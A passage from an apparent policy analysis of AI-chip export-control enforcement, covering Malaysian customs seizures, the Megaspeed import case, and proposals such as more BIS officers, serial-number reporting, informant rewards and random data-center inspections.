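The October seizure at the airport followed another large seizure there in June 2026. Customs officers in June seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Both shipments had false declarations, which officers could check by opening the boxes.

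The Megaspeed entry is the most ambiguous because the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice credit "proactive monitoring" for the start of the investigation, which could mean customs data, seller records, intelligence or all of them. The most informative number came from comparing imports with a physical count, and neither alone would have revealed the gap. Import records were useful again after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Bloomberg found that the company then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia's sales records might not have included those purchases if they came through other suppliers.

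The table cannot establish that inspections never work, because many of their results do not become public. Prosecutors publicize cases that lead to charges, customs officers announce seizures, and journalists write about smugglers who talk. But an officer who finds 40 chips missing may prompt only a refused license or a warning letter that nobody outside BIS hears about. Prosecutors also tend to protect sources, so a case that began with an intercepted message may appear in public as the result of routine monitoring. No list can include diversions that everyone missed or that a smuggler abandoned for fear of a visit.

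A major discovery from an end-use check would have helped BIS during the arguments over Megaspeed. The departments mentioned their check of the company but did not say it had found anything.

### Proposals to find more

The most common proposal is to hire more staff. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. They estimated that smugglers had made around $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. According to Miller & Chevalier, some of the extra money BIS wants for 2027 would pay for specialized engineers. They could help considerably, because they know what the inside of a server should look like and may spot a replica that would fool a generalist.

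The House bill proposes placing 20 officers abroad instead of 11. If the number of checks stayed the same, this would raise the time available for each check from about 1.6 working days to 2.9. That is enough for a proper sample at a large site, but far less than the 13 working days needed for a full count at the hypothetical data center. Malaysia has 117 approved projects, and counting every server once a year at that many sites of the hypothetical center's size would occupy six or seven officers full time. Routine full counts would be a poor use of officers' time, but a full count makes sense when a sample has already revealed a gap.

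Grunewald and Fist argue that a bigger budget could pay for itself. They supported a White House request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, and calculated that penalties for violations involving 2,100 H100s a year would cover the increase. That assumes very large fines, about $58,000 per chip. BIS can collect such fines from established companies. According to Miller & Chevalier, Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur is unlikely to have anything to collect, so most of the revenue would have to come from sellers that ignored warning signs.

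It would be cheaper to make owners report where their chips go. Under Grunewald and Fist's draft, anyone who moves or sells more than 100 of the controlled chips within three months, in a transaction with a foreign party or place, would have to send BIS the serial numbers and the new owner's address by the end of the following month. They think BIS could do this without a larger budget. Officers would then know which serial numbers to look for. But the draft excludes leases, so an operator could lease a whole hall to another company without reporting it, and a patient smuggler could move 100 chips every quarter. Smugglers would also lie. Honest reports would mainly help by making the gaps around dishonest ones easier to see.

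CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* focuses instead on shipment to the buyer. The think tank proposes certified distributors, digital waybills and preapproved logistics companies that report to BIS. These measures would make it harder to repack servers in unmarked boxes on the way to the buyer, but they would not help once a front company has taken delivery and arranged its own transport.

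Rewards for informants look more promising than any of these, because people inside a smuggling operation already know what an inspector has to discover. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to copy a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. By 2024 the program had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, about $5 million each. Under the same terms, a warehouse worker in Malaysia whose tip led to a $200 million penalty could receive $20 million to $60 million. A bill introduced in the Senate in April 2025 would create such a program for export violations and pay for it from fines. Grunewald and Fist would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

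The objections to paying for tips are practical. A reward that depends on a fine is worth nothing if the smuggler cannot pay, so informants would have more reason to report large sellers than shell companies. BIS might also receive more worthless reports than it could handle. Grunewald and Fist suggest limiting rewards to violations worth at least $1 million, which would still include a theft of a few servers. Informants abroad would need protection that the US government cannot always give them. Even so, the evidence for tips is stronger than for any of the other proposals, because an anonymous tip started Singapore's $390 million fraud case with no known promise of a reward.

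Random visits would produce the missing detection figures, though they would probably catch fewer smugglers than targeted visits and would take time from suspicious cases. If officers inspected 60 data centers drawn at random from BIS's list and found nothing wrong, BIS could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of the listed sites would fail the same inspection. At three working days per visit, this would take one officer about nine months. The result would be meaningful only if the operators had almost no warning and the officers tested the machines as well as reading the labels. BIS would need host governments to agree to this in advance.
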